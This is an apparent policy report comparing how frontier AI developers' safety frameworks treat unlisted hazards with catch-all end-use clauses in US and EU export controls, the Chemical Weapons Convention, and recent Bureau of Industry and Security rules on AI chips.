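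This definition doesn't name any hazards. A stock market crash could easily cost more than $1 billion, so the model in the example would probably qualify. The word "foreseeable" also seems to include what a careful person could have foreseen, whether or not anyone at OpenAI did. If so, the definition covers some unforeseen hazards, like the refrigerator latch, as well as unlisted ones. The phrase "a single incident" might cause trouble, though, because OpenAI could count a fraud against a million people as one incident or a million.

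OpenAI then narrows the definition considerably by writing that it "currently addresses" four categories of risk. Its procedures depend on those categories. For example, the company reviews the risk tiers for each category to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. A danger to stock markets would meet the definition, but there would be no tier to compare it with. Because of the word "currently", OpenAI could add a fifth category without changing the definition. The company's lawyers oversee updates to the framework, and OpenAI must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

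The incident response plan is more open in practice, because staff, users, regulators or journalists can report a possible safety incident even if it doesn't fit one of the four categories. If OpenAI decides that it is an incident, a team investigates the cause and, if necessary, contains the damage. This process is probably the best way to get OpenAI to respond to an unlisted hazard, but it usually starts only after something has gone wrong.

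### Freedom to pause, and disclaimers

Anthropic's policy lists a few situations in which the company will delay development, all of which depend on what its competitors are doing. For example, it will delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. When Anthropic (2026) announced this wording in April, it explained that it remains free to pause "in any circumstances" where it considers a pause appropriate.

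That freedom isn't legally new, because any company may stop work on its own product. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, but it could still matter inside the company. Without it, colleagues might tell an employee who proposed a pause over the danger to stock markets that the policy provides for pauses only in the listed situations. But the clause doesn't require Anthropic to pause over any unlisted hazard, however severe. Anthropic could in theory break its promise to "strongly consider" a pause by never discussing one, but only insiders would know.

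Other companies reserve similar powers. Google says other considerations may lead it to apply stricter safeguards than its framework specifies. OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without the internal safety group, including to stop a model quickly or to release one.

Stating that a policy is incomplete does even less to address unlisted risks. Anthropic writes that its policy is "not designed to be comprehensive", mainly to explain why it handles some legal requirements in separate documents. This disclaimer is honest, and it discourages readers from assuming that an omitted hazard is harmless. Google's rule for models below every threshold encourages that assumption. But Anthropic's disclaimer also refers readers from a policy with thresholds to other documents, such as the usage policy, that may not have any.

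### How the frameworks score

Most of the evidence on how well developers look for unlisted risks concerns their written policies. Stelling and colleagues published the most detailed assessment in December 2025. They drew 65 criteria from established practice in safety-critical industries and applied them to twelve frameworks. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process.

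Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so companies could have improved considerably by copying one another. Copying would have helped much less with the search for unknown risks, where scores were 10 per cent or less. Stelling and colleagues named the lack of a systematic search for unknown risks as one of the most serious gaps, along with missing limits on acceptable risk and missing thresholds for a pause.

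These scores need careful interpretation because they measure published documents and because the graders looked for a particular method, open-ended red teaming. SaferAI, a French non-profit, had already proposed that method, and Malcolm Murray is an author of both the proposal and the assessment. A company that searched for unlisted risks in another way might deserve more credit than it got. Even so, a score near zero suggests that most of the frameworks described hardly any method.

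In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, a panel of independent experts grades companies in several areas, including safety frameworks. No company scored above a C+ overall in the winter 2025 edition. Some frameworks had become fuller by the summer 2026 edition, but a letter grade for a whole framework gives little information about the search for unlisted risks.

There is much less evidence about what companies actually do. ailabwatch alleges that OpenAI ignored its 2023 promise to have independent auditors check its scorecard. That promise was much firmer than most of the wording on unlisted risks. If so, even a clear duty may have little effect without enforcement.

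### Searching without a list

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describes SaferAI's method. A developer first reviews the published literature to decide which known risks apply to its model, then uses open-ended red teaming to look for risks the literature has missed. For each serious candidate, the developer works out the steps that could lead from the model to harm and uses them to help set thresholds and safeguards, as it would for any listed hazard.

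Red teaming means attacking a system, or trying to misuse it, to find its weaknesses. Testers usually have a target, such as getting a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, but in open-ended red teaming they have no fixed target. A developer might give the model to a former stock trader, an engineer from an electricity company and a fraud investigator, and ask each what they could do with it that would worry their old colleagues. The trader might well find the danger to stock markets by looking for it, while other testers would have to come across it by luck.

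This would make a promise to search much more concrete than a statement that the company "continues to assess" other domains, which outsiders can't verify. They could check whether the company hired twenty outside experts for a month, what access the experts had, and what happened to their findings.

Testers can find only what they have the knowledge and imagination to look for. They can find hazards that the developer had not foreseen, but they cannot find unforeseeable ones. Because they work before release, they will mostly miss uses that depend on customers' own tools and harms that build up slowly across millions of users. If they find nothing, the model might be safe, or they might have had the wrong expertise for finding its hazards.

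Two separate teams of testers could estimate how many hazards they have both missed by comparing their lists. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. Software engineers have used the same idea to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. If one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15 and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25. The teams have found 23 different hazards between them, so about two are left. If only three are on both lists, the estimated total rises to 100, and about 68 are left. The calculation assumes that the teams think independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Real teams will tend to spot the same obvious dangers, so the true number left is probably higher.

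Open-ended red teaming can reveal a hazard that nobody foresaw, but what the developer does about it still depends on the rest of its policy. If the trader shows that a model can crash a market, the developer has to decide how bad that is and whether to delay the release. It will have no threshold to guide it, because the hazard isn't on the policy's list.

### The case for discretion

Developers have good reasons not to write detailed rules for cases they can't describe. For example, after the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported several ways in which it had fallen short of the exact text. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, partly because its staff were improving the tests. It had also replaced some placeholder tasks in the policy with tests it considered better, although one reading of the text required it to amend the policy first. In both cases, more careful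 work conflicted with the company's own rules. Anthropic has since concluded that fixed lists of controls for future models are "overly rigid".

Some safeguards also work without a list of risks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, arranges the company's safeguards by stage: containment during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release. A sealed test environment can stop a model from trading on a real stock exchange even if nobody foresaw that danger. Such general protection may well do more good against unforeseen hazards than any catch-all clause.

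Honesty is another reason for a developer not to promise to find every unknown risk, because it could not fulfil that promise. When Anthropic replaced many of its firm commitments in February 2026, GovAI judged that, on balance, it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice.

Critics reply that nobody can hold a company to a promise that leaves everything to its own judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle and complained that the change broke promises many people had relied on. ailabwatch expects OpenAI to do what its leaders want, regardless of what its framework says about advisory groups and boards. Anthropic partly agrees with the critics. It admits that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment,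 and it would prefer third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

The developers' case for freedom is much stronger when it comes to responding to hazards than searching for them. Nobody can specify the right safeguard against an unidentified danger in advance, so a company needs some freedom in how it responds. But it can promise to search without knowing what it will find. Anthropic's difficulties came from rules about exactly how and when to test for known hazards, and a duty to search could leave the methods open. For instance, a developer could promise to have outside experts spend 500 hours examining each major model without a list of hazards, and to publish a summary of what they found and what it did about it. If some details would help an attacker, it could give those to a regulator instead.

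## End-use catch-alls in export controls

Most of what a developer's policy says about unlisted risks is worded in a way that would make a breach hard for outsiders to show. Export control law has a firmer kind of catch-all clause, and companies that ignored it have paid large fines. Governments have used such clauses for more than thirty years, mainly on dual-use goods, commercial products that could also help someone make weapons.

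### Why governments added the clause

In 1990 Consarc, a furnace maker in New Jersey, was preparing to ship high-temperature furnaces to Iraq. Iraq said it would use them to make artificial limbs for wounded soldiers. The furnaces could also melt metals for nuclear weapons, but the US Department of Commerce had told Consarc that it could ship them without a licence. The White House stopped the shipment in July, about two weeks before Iraq invaded Kuwait.

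Export control lists set technical limits, such as the precision of a machine tool, and a determined buyer can order something just below the limit. Iraq bought many unlisted goods for its weapons programmes during the 1980s. In December 1990 President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which made the need for a licence depend on what the buyer planned to do with a product, even if the product was on no list. The United States already had a similar rule for nuclear uses, and the initiative extended the approach to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons. *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a chapter in a report by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these controls, includes the nuclear rule in the initiative too.

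The chemical and biological clause applied only to some countries until the Bureau extended it worldwide in *Amendments Affecting the Country Scope of the Chemical/Biological End-User/End-Use Controls* (2005).

### The control list and General Prohibition Five

Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions*, a company may export without a licence unless the regulations require one. The company first looks for its product on the Commerce Control List, which describes goods, software and technology by their technical features. Each entry gives a reason for control, and a chart shows which destinations require a licence for that reason. For example, the bureau's *Control Policy* requires a licence for certain chemical weapons ingredients unless they are going to a member of the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their controls on such goods. A product that is not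 on the list usually needs no licence.

General Prohibition Five is the main exception. Without a licence, a company may not knowingly send any item under the regulations to a use or user that Part 744 of the regulations prohibits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024) sets out the prohibited uses, including:

- *Nuclear:* work on nuclear explosives, and some work on reactors and nuclear fuel, outside a group of exempt countries
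- *Missiles and drones:* systems that deliver weapons of mass destruction, with an exception for some NATO nuclear forces, and any rocket or drone with a range of at least 300 kilometres in certain countries
- *Chemical and biological weapons:* everything from design to repair, anywhere in the world
- *Military intelligence:* support for the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

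Part 744 describes these four uses in some detail. *EAR Part 744*, a training presentation by Tongele, Johnson and other Bureau staff, explains that uranium mining and fusion reactors generally fall outside the nuclear clause. But the clauses for the four uses apply to almost any product. A related prohibition also covers services and foreign goods, so an American engineer abroad may not repair a German pump if they know it serves a chemical weapons plant.

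### What the exporter has to know

The prohibition applies only if the exporter has "knowledge", which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines more broadly than the word's everyday meaning. An exporter has knowledge of a circumstance if it knows that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur, or if it has "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer this awareness from evidence that the exporter consciously disregarded facts it knew or wilfully avoided learning the facts.

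"Reason to know" has the same definition, which is narrower than the phrase suggests. Read literally, it doesn't cover an exporter who was merely careless and never suspected anything, even if a sensible person would have worked out the truth. According to Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, the "high probability" standard targets wilful blindness. The standard has been part of American anti-bribery law since 1988 and of the export rules since 1996.

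The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains how a company should act under this standard in *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*. A red flag is an odd circumstance that suggests an improper use, user or destination. In one example, a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers. In others, a customer pays cash for very expensive equipment when the seller would normally offer financing, or wants a product without knowing what it does. The list is itself open-ended, because it only gives examples of what should cause suspicion.

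A company that notices a red flag has to ask about it. If the answers explain the red flag, the company may go ahead. Otherwise it should either drop the sale or give the Bureau all the relevant information, normally in a licence application, and wait. Without a red flag or an express requirement elsewhere in the rules, the company can rely on what the customer tells it.

The Bureau also warns companies not to "self-blind". Telling sales staff to stop customers from discussing how they will use a product doesn't protect the company, and officials would usually treat such a policy as a reason for a harsher penalty. One employee's knowledge can also count as the company's, so firms need a way to pass worrying information to senior staff.

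Part 744 treats uncertainty about missiles more strictly. If an exporter knows that its product will go into a rocket or drone in certain countries but can't determine the range, it needs a licence. For most other products, an exporter who honestly doesn't know the use may ship.

### "Is informed" notices

Because a government may know things about a buyer that no exporter could, the Bureau can give a company an "is informed" notice, which requires a licence for a particular sale, or for sales of specified items to a particular customer. The Bureau needs to find only an "unacceptable risk" that someone will use the goods for a prohibited purpose or divert them to one. A senior official must give or direct the notice, and if it comes by telephone, a signed letter must follow within two working days. If the goods are already on their way, the company must stop the transaction until it gets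 a licence.

A notice makes the rule much more predictable for the company that receives it, because the company no longer has to judge whether what it knows triggers the rule. But other companies may never hear about a notice sent by private letter, and the lack of a notice doesn't excuse an exporter with knowledge of its own.

The Bureau can also notify all exporters at once by publicly naming a buyer. Its Entity List names organisations and people that may act against American national security or foreign policy, and specifies which exports to them need a licence. A separate list of military users had 57 entries, all in China, when Tongele and colleagues described it. That list is not exhaustive, so exporters still have to check other buyers in the countries it covers.

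### An order for egg incubators

Suppose a US company makes incubators for poultry farms, and a trading firm abroad orders twenty. The incubators are not on the control list, the buyer's country is not under a US embargo, and the buyer is not on any list of restricted parties. The company would normally need no licence.

But its sales manager notices that the trading firm has never dealt in poultry and has turned down the free installation and training. Both details resemble red flags in the Bureau's guidance, so the company has to ask what the incubators are for.

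The trading firm might have an innocent explanation. Vaccine makers grow influenza virus in fertile eggs, and the firm might show that it is supplying a new vaccine factory that has its own engineers. The company could then ship the incubators without a licence.

But suppose the buyer names a government laboratory instead, and one of the company's engineers has seen credible reports that the laboratory develops biological weapons. The company is now likely aware of a high probability that the laboratory will use the incubators for that purpose, so it has to drop the sale or apply for a licence.

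Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, officials then ask whether the export would make a "material contribution" to chemical or biological weapons. They consider how the laboratory would use the incubators, how much the incubators would help, the country's record on weapons proliferation and any assurances from the buyer. If they find a material contribution, they must deny the licence. The Bureau's licensing policy treats any export intended for a biological weapons programme as a material contribution, so it probably would not help the company to argue that farm suppliers everywhere sell similar incubators and that twenty more would make little difference.

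The clause covers a product that nobody would think to put on a list of weapons equipment, but it depends heavily on the buyer being careless. If the laboratory had ordered the incubators through a real poultry business, the company would have seen no red flag and could have shipped them lawfully.

### The European version

The European Union's main export control law for dual-use goods, Regulation 2021/821, has a similar clause. Article 4 covers unlisted dual-use items that may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that can carry them. It also covers unlisted items that may be intended for military use in countries under an arms embargo, or as parts for military goods exported from a member state without permission.

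An exporter's duty under Article 4 depends on how it learned about the use:

- *Informed:* if the national authority tells the exporter that the goods are or may be intended for one of these uses, the exporter needs a licence.
- *Aware:* if the exporter itself knows of the intended use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.
- *Suspicious:* if the exporter only has grounds for suspicion, it has a duty only where a member state has passed its own law to that effect.

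An American exporter that knows its product is intended for a prohibited end use needs a licence even if no official has looked at the sale. The European procedure is more predictable for an exporter that has notified the authority, because the authority must then decide whether the catch-all applies.

Article 5 covers surveillance technology. After rebels took Tripoli in 2011, journalists found a monitoring centre where Muammar Gaddafi's government had spied on Libyans' internet traffic with equipment from Amesys, a French company. The European catch-all at the time covered weapons and military uses, but not a government's repression of its own citizens. The EU adopted Article 5 in 2021.

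Article 5 applies to unlisted "cyber-surveillance items", which the regulation defines as dual-use items specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. The uses it covers are internal repression and serious violations of human rights or international humanitarian law. As under Article 4, an exporter needs a licence if the authority informs it of such a use, and must notify the authority if it is aware of one. Under Article 5, though, the exporter's awareness depends on its "due diligence findings", which implies that it has investigated. In its 2024 guidelines, the European Commission explained that awareness requires positive knowledge, not just a possibility of misuse, but that exporters can't remain passive and should take steps to learn about the risks of a sale.

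### Open items, closed uses

These export clauses can apply to any item, but only when it is intended for a use on a fixed list. A US exporter may need a licence for an egg incubator, a pump or a product that nobody has invented yet if the buyer plans one of those uses. If a customer planned to use an ordinary computer to crash a stock market, Part 744 would not normally require a licence, even if the exporter knew about the plan.

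AI frameworks have the opposite problem. The developer knows which items the framework covers, because they are its own most capable models, but the framework's list of dangerous uses may be incomplete. A framework that copied Part 744 would cover more models, perhaps including some below the capability thresholds if a user clearly wanted a biological weapon, but it would not cover any new kinds of harm.

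| Rule | Items it covers | Uses it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Part 744, main weapons clauses | Almost anything under US export law | Listed weapons uses |
| EU Article 4 | Any unlisted dual-use item | Listed weapons and military uses |
| EU Article 5 | Unlisted cyber-surveillance items | Repression and serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any toxic chemical or its ingredients | Every purpose except permitted ones |
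| Typical AI framework | The developer's most capable models | Listed hazards |

A closed list of uses keeps a catch-all clause reasonably predictable, even though the clause covers almost any product. An exporter can't investigate every possible harm from every product, but it can train its staff to watch for a few. Most people also recognise a nuclear weapons programme as dangerous, so the exporter doesn't have to decide for itself how bad the use is.

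The drawback of listing uses is that governments have to notice each new one and add it, as the Amesys case shows. The American list has grown in this way, and now includes some military uses in certain countries and, since 2022, the production of advanced chips and supercomputers that can train AI models.

The Entity List is a partial exception. Its standard, a threat to American security or foreign policy, is broad enough to include a use that no other part of the rules mentions. But an exporter has no duty under the Entity List to consider that standard until a committee from several government departments has identified the organisation, so the broad wording helps only after the government has noticed the danger.

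### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, lists the permitted purposes instead of the forbidden ones. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Any such chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the *general purpose criterion*.

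The permitted purposes include law enforcement, protection against chemical weapons, and peaceful activities such as industry, farming, research and medicine. Armies may also use toxic chemicals for purposes that don't depend on their toxicity as a method of warfare, such as fuelling rockets. A water company can therefore keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but chlorine in an army's bombs is a chemical weapon.

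The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which mainly determine what states must declare and inspectors must check. The prohibition doesn't depend on the schedules. Chlorine is on none of them, yet international investigators treated it as a chemical weapon when they found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped it on the town of Saraqib in 2018. Member states added Novichok nerve agents to the schedules in 2019, a year after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury, but the convention had already prohibited them as weapons.

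The criterion covers poisons its drafters had never heard of and hostile purposes they had not imagined. This wide coverage is workable because the rule concerns one property, toxicity, and a few broad categories describe nearly all legitimate uses of toxic chemicals. A list of legitimate uses would be much harder to write for a general-purpose AI model, because it would have to include "research" and "business", and both could include some very dangerous projects.

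Even the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention does not cover every unforeseen harm, because it depends on intention. A chemical made for a peaceful purpose remains lawful under the convention if it later turns out to damage the environment, so the criterion would not have helped with the refrigerator gases that damaged the ozone layer.

### How the American clause works in practice

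It is hard to tell how often the knowledge standard stops a dangerous sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted 149 companies and other organisations that applied in 2003 for licences they needed because of what they knew about a use or user, according to its *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004). The Bureau processed about 30,500 licence applications of all kinds in 2025, according to its *FY2025 BIS Annual Report*. The two figures count different things more than twenty years apart, but they suggest that the knowledge standard produces only a small share of applications.

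A catch-all clause can have a substantial effect even when few exporters apply for licenses, because an exporter who sees an unexplained red flag may drop the sale instead. An exporter who never notices the red flag doesn't apply either, and the statistics don't distinguish between the two cases.

Approval rates are misleading for a similar reason. The Bureau approved most applications to export to Chinese companies on the Entity List, but Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported this was partly because most companies don't apply if they expect a denial. The Bureau also said that exporters never fully use many of the licences they get. It described the Entity List as a backstop to broader controls on sensitive technology for China in its summary of licensing data from 2018 to 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

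Congress will not learn much more about the knowledge standard from a reporting law it passed in 2025. The annual reports cover only applications to export to buyers that are in countries under a US arms embargo and on either the Entity List or the list of military users (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). They would not include an application that a company made because of its own suspicions about an unlisted buyer.

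Companies can be prosecuted for breaching end-use controls. In 1998 a Russian subsidiary of IBM pleaded guilty to exporting computers to Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and paid an $8.5 million fine. The charges concerned what the company had reason to believe about how the laboratory would use the computers. Today the maximum civil fine is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the sale, whichever is greater. According to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*, a senior enforcement official considers this too low to deter violations. The official also said that export enforcement as a whole produced $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties in fiscal year 2025.

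### Exporters' complaints

Exporters often complain that they can't tell when they "know" something. After the Bureau charged a company called Amplifier Research with "acting with knowledge" of illegal exports, Export Law Blog pointed out that the definition of knowledge doesn't explain when a company, as opposed to a person, knows a fact, or whether every employee's knowledge counts. The Bureau partly answers this in its guidance, where it warns that an employee's knowledge can count but doesn't specify when it will.

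In 2004 the Bureau tried to make the standard clearer. It proposed that an exporter would have knowledge of a fact if a reasonable person in its position would conclude that the fact was "more likely than not". It also planned to expand its published list of red flags from 12 to 23. Under the proposal, a company that reported its red flags and how it had resolved them could get a "safe harbor", or protection from penalties, if the Bureau agreed or chose not to object.

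The Bureau argued that the new definition would change little in practice, because a business that sees signs of a weapons programme will apply for a licence or give up the sale without calculating whether the probability is "high" or merely above one half. It also said that lawyers and exporters already understood "more likely than not" better, and pointed to the telephone advice and written opinions it offers to uncertain exporters.

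But the change could have mattered for unforeseen uses. Under the existing definition, an exporter who honestly never thought of a danger probably doesn't have knowledge of it. Under a reasonable-person test, the exporter could be liable for missing a danger that a careful person would have seen, much like the maker of the refrigerator latch. The proposal might therefore have improved coverage of the listed uses, though it would not have added new ones.

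The Bureau of Industry and Security received 18 comments on the proposal, and its *Record of Comments* names Boeing, Sun Microsystems and the Semiconductor Industry Association among the commenters. The Office of Advocacy, an independent advocate for small firms within the US Small Business Administration, asked the Bureau to study the proposal's effect on those firms (*Advocacy Urges Commerce to Analyze Impacts on Small Exporters*, 2004). The most common objection was that the Bureau was changing the standard while claiming only to clarify it. Several commenters predicted that few companies would use the safe harbour, and some thought that applying for a licence would be simpler and probably faster. The Bureau withdrew the whole proposal in 2006, concluding that it would neither clarify exporters' responsibilities nor make the rules more effective (Federal Register, 2006).

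Exporters made a similar request in 2024, when the Bureau proposed wider controls on help for foreign military, intelligence and security services. Tongele and colleagues report that the Bureau received about 70 comments. Several commenters asked it to apply the new limits on Americans' activities only to organisations on the Entity List, which would have meant that exporters checked a list of names instead of using their own judgement.

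A list of names is easier to follow, but a buyer can get around it by ordering through a subsidiary. In September 2025 the Bureau tried to close this gap with its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to unlisted companies at least half owned by listed ones. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), this departed from a longstanding policy of applying such controls only to the names and addresses on the list. Exporters would have had to investigate who owned each foreign customer, even if the customer itself was not listed. Less than two months later, during trade negotiations with China, the Bureau suspended the rule until November 2026.

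## Catch-all export controls applied to AI

The company in the egg incubator example could ask its customer what the incubators were for, and a truthful answer would have settled whether the company needed a licence. A company that sells AI chips can ask the same question, but its customer may not know the answer. The chips that train a translation model could train almost any other model, and a bank, a hospital and a spy agency can all use the same large language model.

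### The policy statement of May 2025

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide. On May 13, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a policy statement on how the existing catch-all clauses in Part 744 apply to AI.

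BIS (2025) had determined that access to advanced chips for training AI models could help China, and other countries under a US arms embargo, with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Both uses were already in Part 744, so the statement did not lengthen the list. It explained how a company could contribute to a listed use by supplying computing power. Three activities may need a licence if the company knows that the model will serve one of those two uses:

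- *Selling chips:* exporting advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a cloud company or anyone else who will use them to train a model for a company headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country
- *Changing the use of chips:* transferring chips that are already abroad, for instance in a cloud company's data centre, to such training
- *Helping:* any support, contract work or employment by an American that may assist such training.

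BIS also warned that a foreign company that trains such a model could be added to the Entity List even if it broke no rule.

Separate guidance from the same day gives warning signs that someone may be diverting chips. The law firm's summary in WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) includes these:

- the customer never received such chips before 2022, when the United States began restricting them
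- the customer gives only a home address but orders far more chips than one person could use
- the final recipient's business does not normally need many advanced chips
- the customer's address matches or resembles that of a restricted party
- a data centre operator does not confirm that it has the infrastructure to run the chips
- a cloud company cannot confirm that its own customers have their headquarters outside China.

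These signs all concern who the buyer is and where the chips will end up, and none would help a seller work out what people will do with a model after training.

### What a chip supplier can know

Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) gives chip suppliers two questions to ask. The first is whether the chips will be used to train a model for a customer from China or another embargoed country. If so, this is a red flag, and the supplier must ask whether it knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

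Suppose that in June 2025 an American company sells servers to a data centre in Norway, which plans to rent them to a Chinese start-up. The start-up is training a general-purpose language model and wants to sell a writing assistant. When the supplier asks, the start-up truthfully says so. Two years later, a Chinese military intelligence unit uses the model to sort intercepted messages.

It is unclear whether the supplier had "knowledge" in 2025. It had no evidence that anyone in military intelligence wanted this particular model. If that is enough to clear the supplier, the clause will rarely apply, because few developers disclose that they are training a model for intelligence agencies. But the supplier also knew that good language models spread widely, especially if the developer publishes the weights, and that intelligence agencies have a lot of text to sort. One could argue that it was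 therefore aware of a high probability that some military intelligence unit would use the model. The clause would then cover nearly every capable model that a Chinese company trains.

The policy statement doesn't settle whether exporters have "knowledge", because BIS found only that access to chips "has the potential to enable" the prohibited uses, which is much weaker than a high probability. WilmerHale's lawyers think the guidance BIS issued the same day itself gives exporters that knowledge. Even if they are right, exporters learned only of a general risk from the statement, and they still can't tell which models militaries will obtain.

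Part 744 also applies to each transaction separately, which is awkward for a product with so many possible uses. Suppose a supplier sells chips to twenty Chinese developers and puts the chance that military intelligence will use each resulting model at 10 per cent. The supplier is not aware of a high probability of prohibited use for any single sale, so it lacks knowledge about each one. But if the chances are independent, the probability that military intelligence will use at least one of the models is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, so the supplier could be fairly sure that its chips would contribute to a prohibited use.

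The standard works much better when the fact in question already exists. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty to exporting without a licence and faced combined penalties of $140 million. One of its customers was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" this. Cadence could have found out who its customer was, but a chip supplier in 2025 could not have found out who was going to use a model in 2027.

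### What BIS has added since

The policy statement is probably still in effect as of December 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security released Policy Statement clarifying export controls* (2025), an entry in a tracker of technology rules, lists it as adopted. BIS formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, but its summary of the decision does not mention the statement. In any case, the duty comes from Part 744, which the statement only interprets.

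BIS now relies more heavily on rules that don't require a supplier to predict how anyone will use a model. One, from November 2023, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company operates elsewhere. After May 2025, exporters were unsure whether BIS still enforced this rule. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that it did, according to *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). The guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using the chips they had but didn't define the term. *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap in the rules.

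A Chinese company could also rent chips instead of buying them. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export rules, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, narrows that opening. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. That is roughly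 760 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip since 2022. The threshold applies to a single data centre or several linked ones.

The rule still depends on the supplier's "knowledge", but of facts that the supplier can investigate. It can ask a data centre who rents the chips and how many, whereas nobody can tell it what a model will do in two years. The rule also applies after the original export, so a data centre that later starts renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies needs a licence at that point.

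The new test is cruder, though. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s to look for antibiotics exceeds the threshold, but a weapons laboratory that rents 500 doesn't, and only the older clauses could cover it. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, because they don't pose the same threat. It is taking comments until January 2027, so it may add more exemptions.

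The usual end-use clauses, such as Part 744's weapons clauses, apply to any buyer but only to listed uses, while the November rule applies to any use but only to some buyers. Under the new rule, a licence officer could consider a use of AI that nobody has thought of, because the licence requirement doesn't depend on naming a use. But the rule doesn't cover a customer from Norway, for example, even if that customer is dangerous.

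### Notices to chip and software companies

BIS can avoid the question of what an exporter knows by sending an "is informed" notice, as it did to Nvidia in 2025. Nvidia could not sell its leading AI processors to China after 2022, as Fortune (2025) reported, so it designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fall within the limits. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence too, as did any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. It cited the risk that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer or diverted to one. On April 14 it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, disclosed the notice on April 15 and estimated charges of up to $5.5 billion.

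Nvidia (2025) reported in May that the actual charge, for excess stock and purchase commitments, was $4.5 billion. The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s during the quarter but could not ship another $2.5 billion that it had planned, according to The Decoder (2025). Its forecast for the following quarter allowed for $8 billion of lost H20 revenue, according to Alpha Spread's *Q1-2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Nvidia could absorb this, as few other companies could, because its revenue was $44.1 billion in the quarter of the notice.

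The government began to soften the indefinite requirement within months. In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had assured it that it would grant licences for the H20, and in August President Trump said Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue. The following January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips, subject to conditions such as a cap on the share going to China. Nine months after stopping H20 exports, the government was willing to consider licences for a chip with roughly six times the H20's processing performance.

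Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data centre computing in China in its forecast for the quarter to October 2026, even though BIS had approved licences for chip sales there. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records of licences approved between December 2025 and May 2026 for chips from Nvidia and AMD. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped".

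In late May 2025, BIS told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licences to supply chip-design software to China. Engineers use this software to design chips for everything from cars to AI servers. Synopsys withdrew its financial forecasts for the quarter and the year. In early July, after a trade agreement between the United States and China, BIS lifted the requirement and the companies restored their customers' access.

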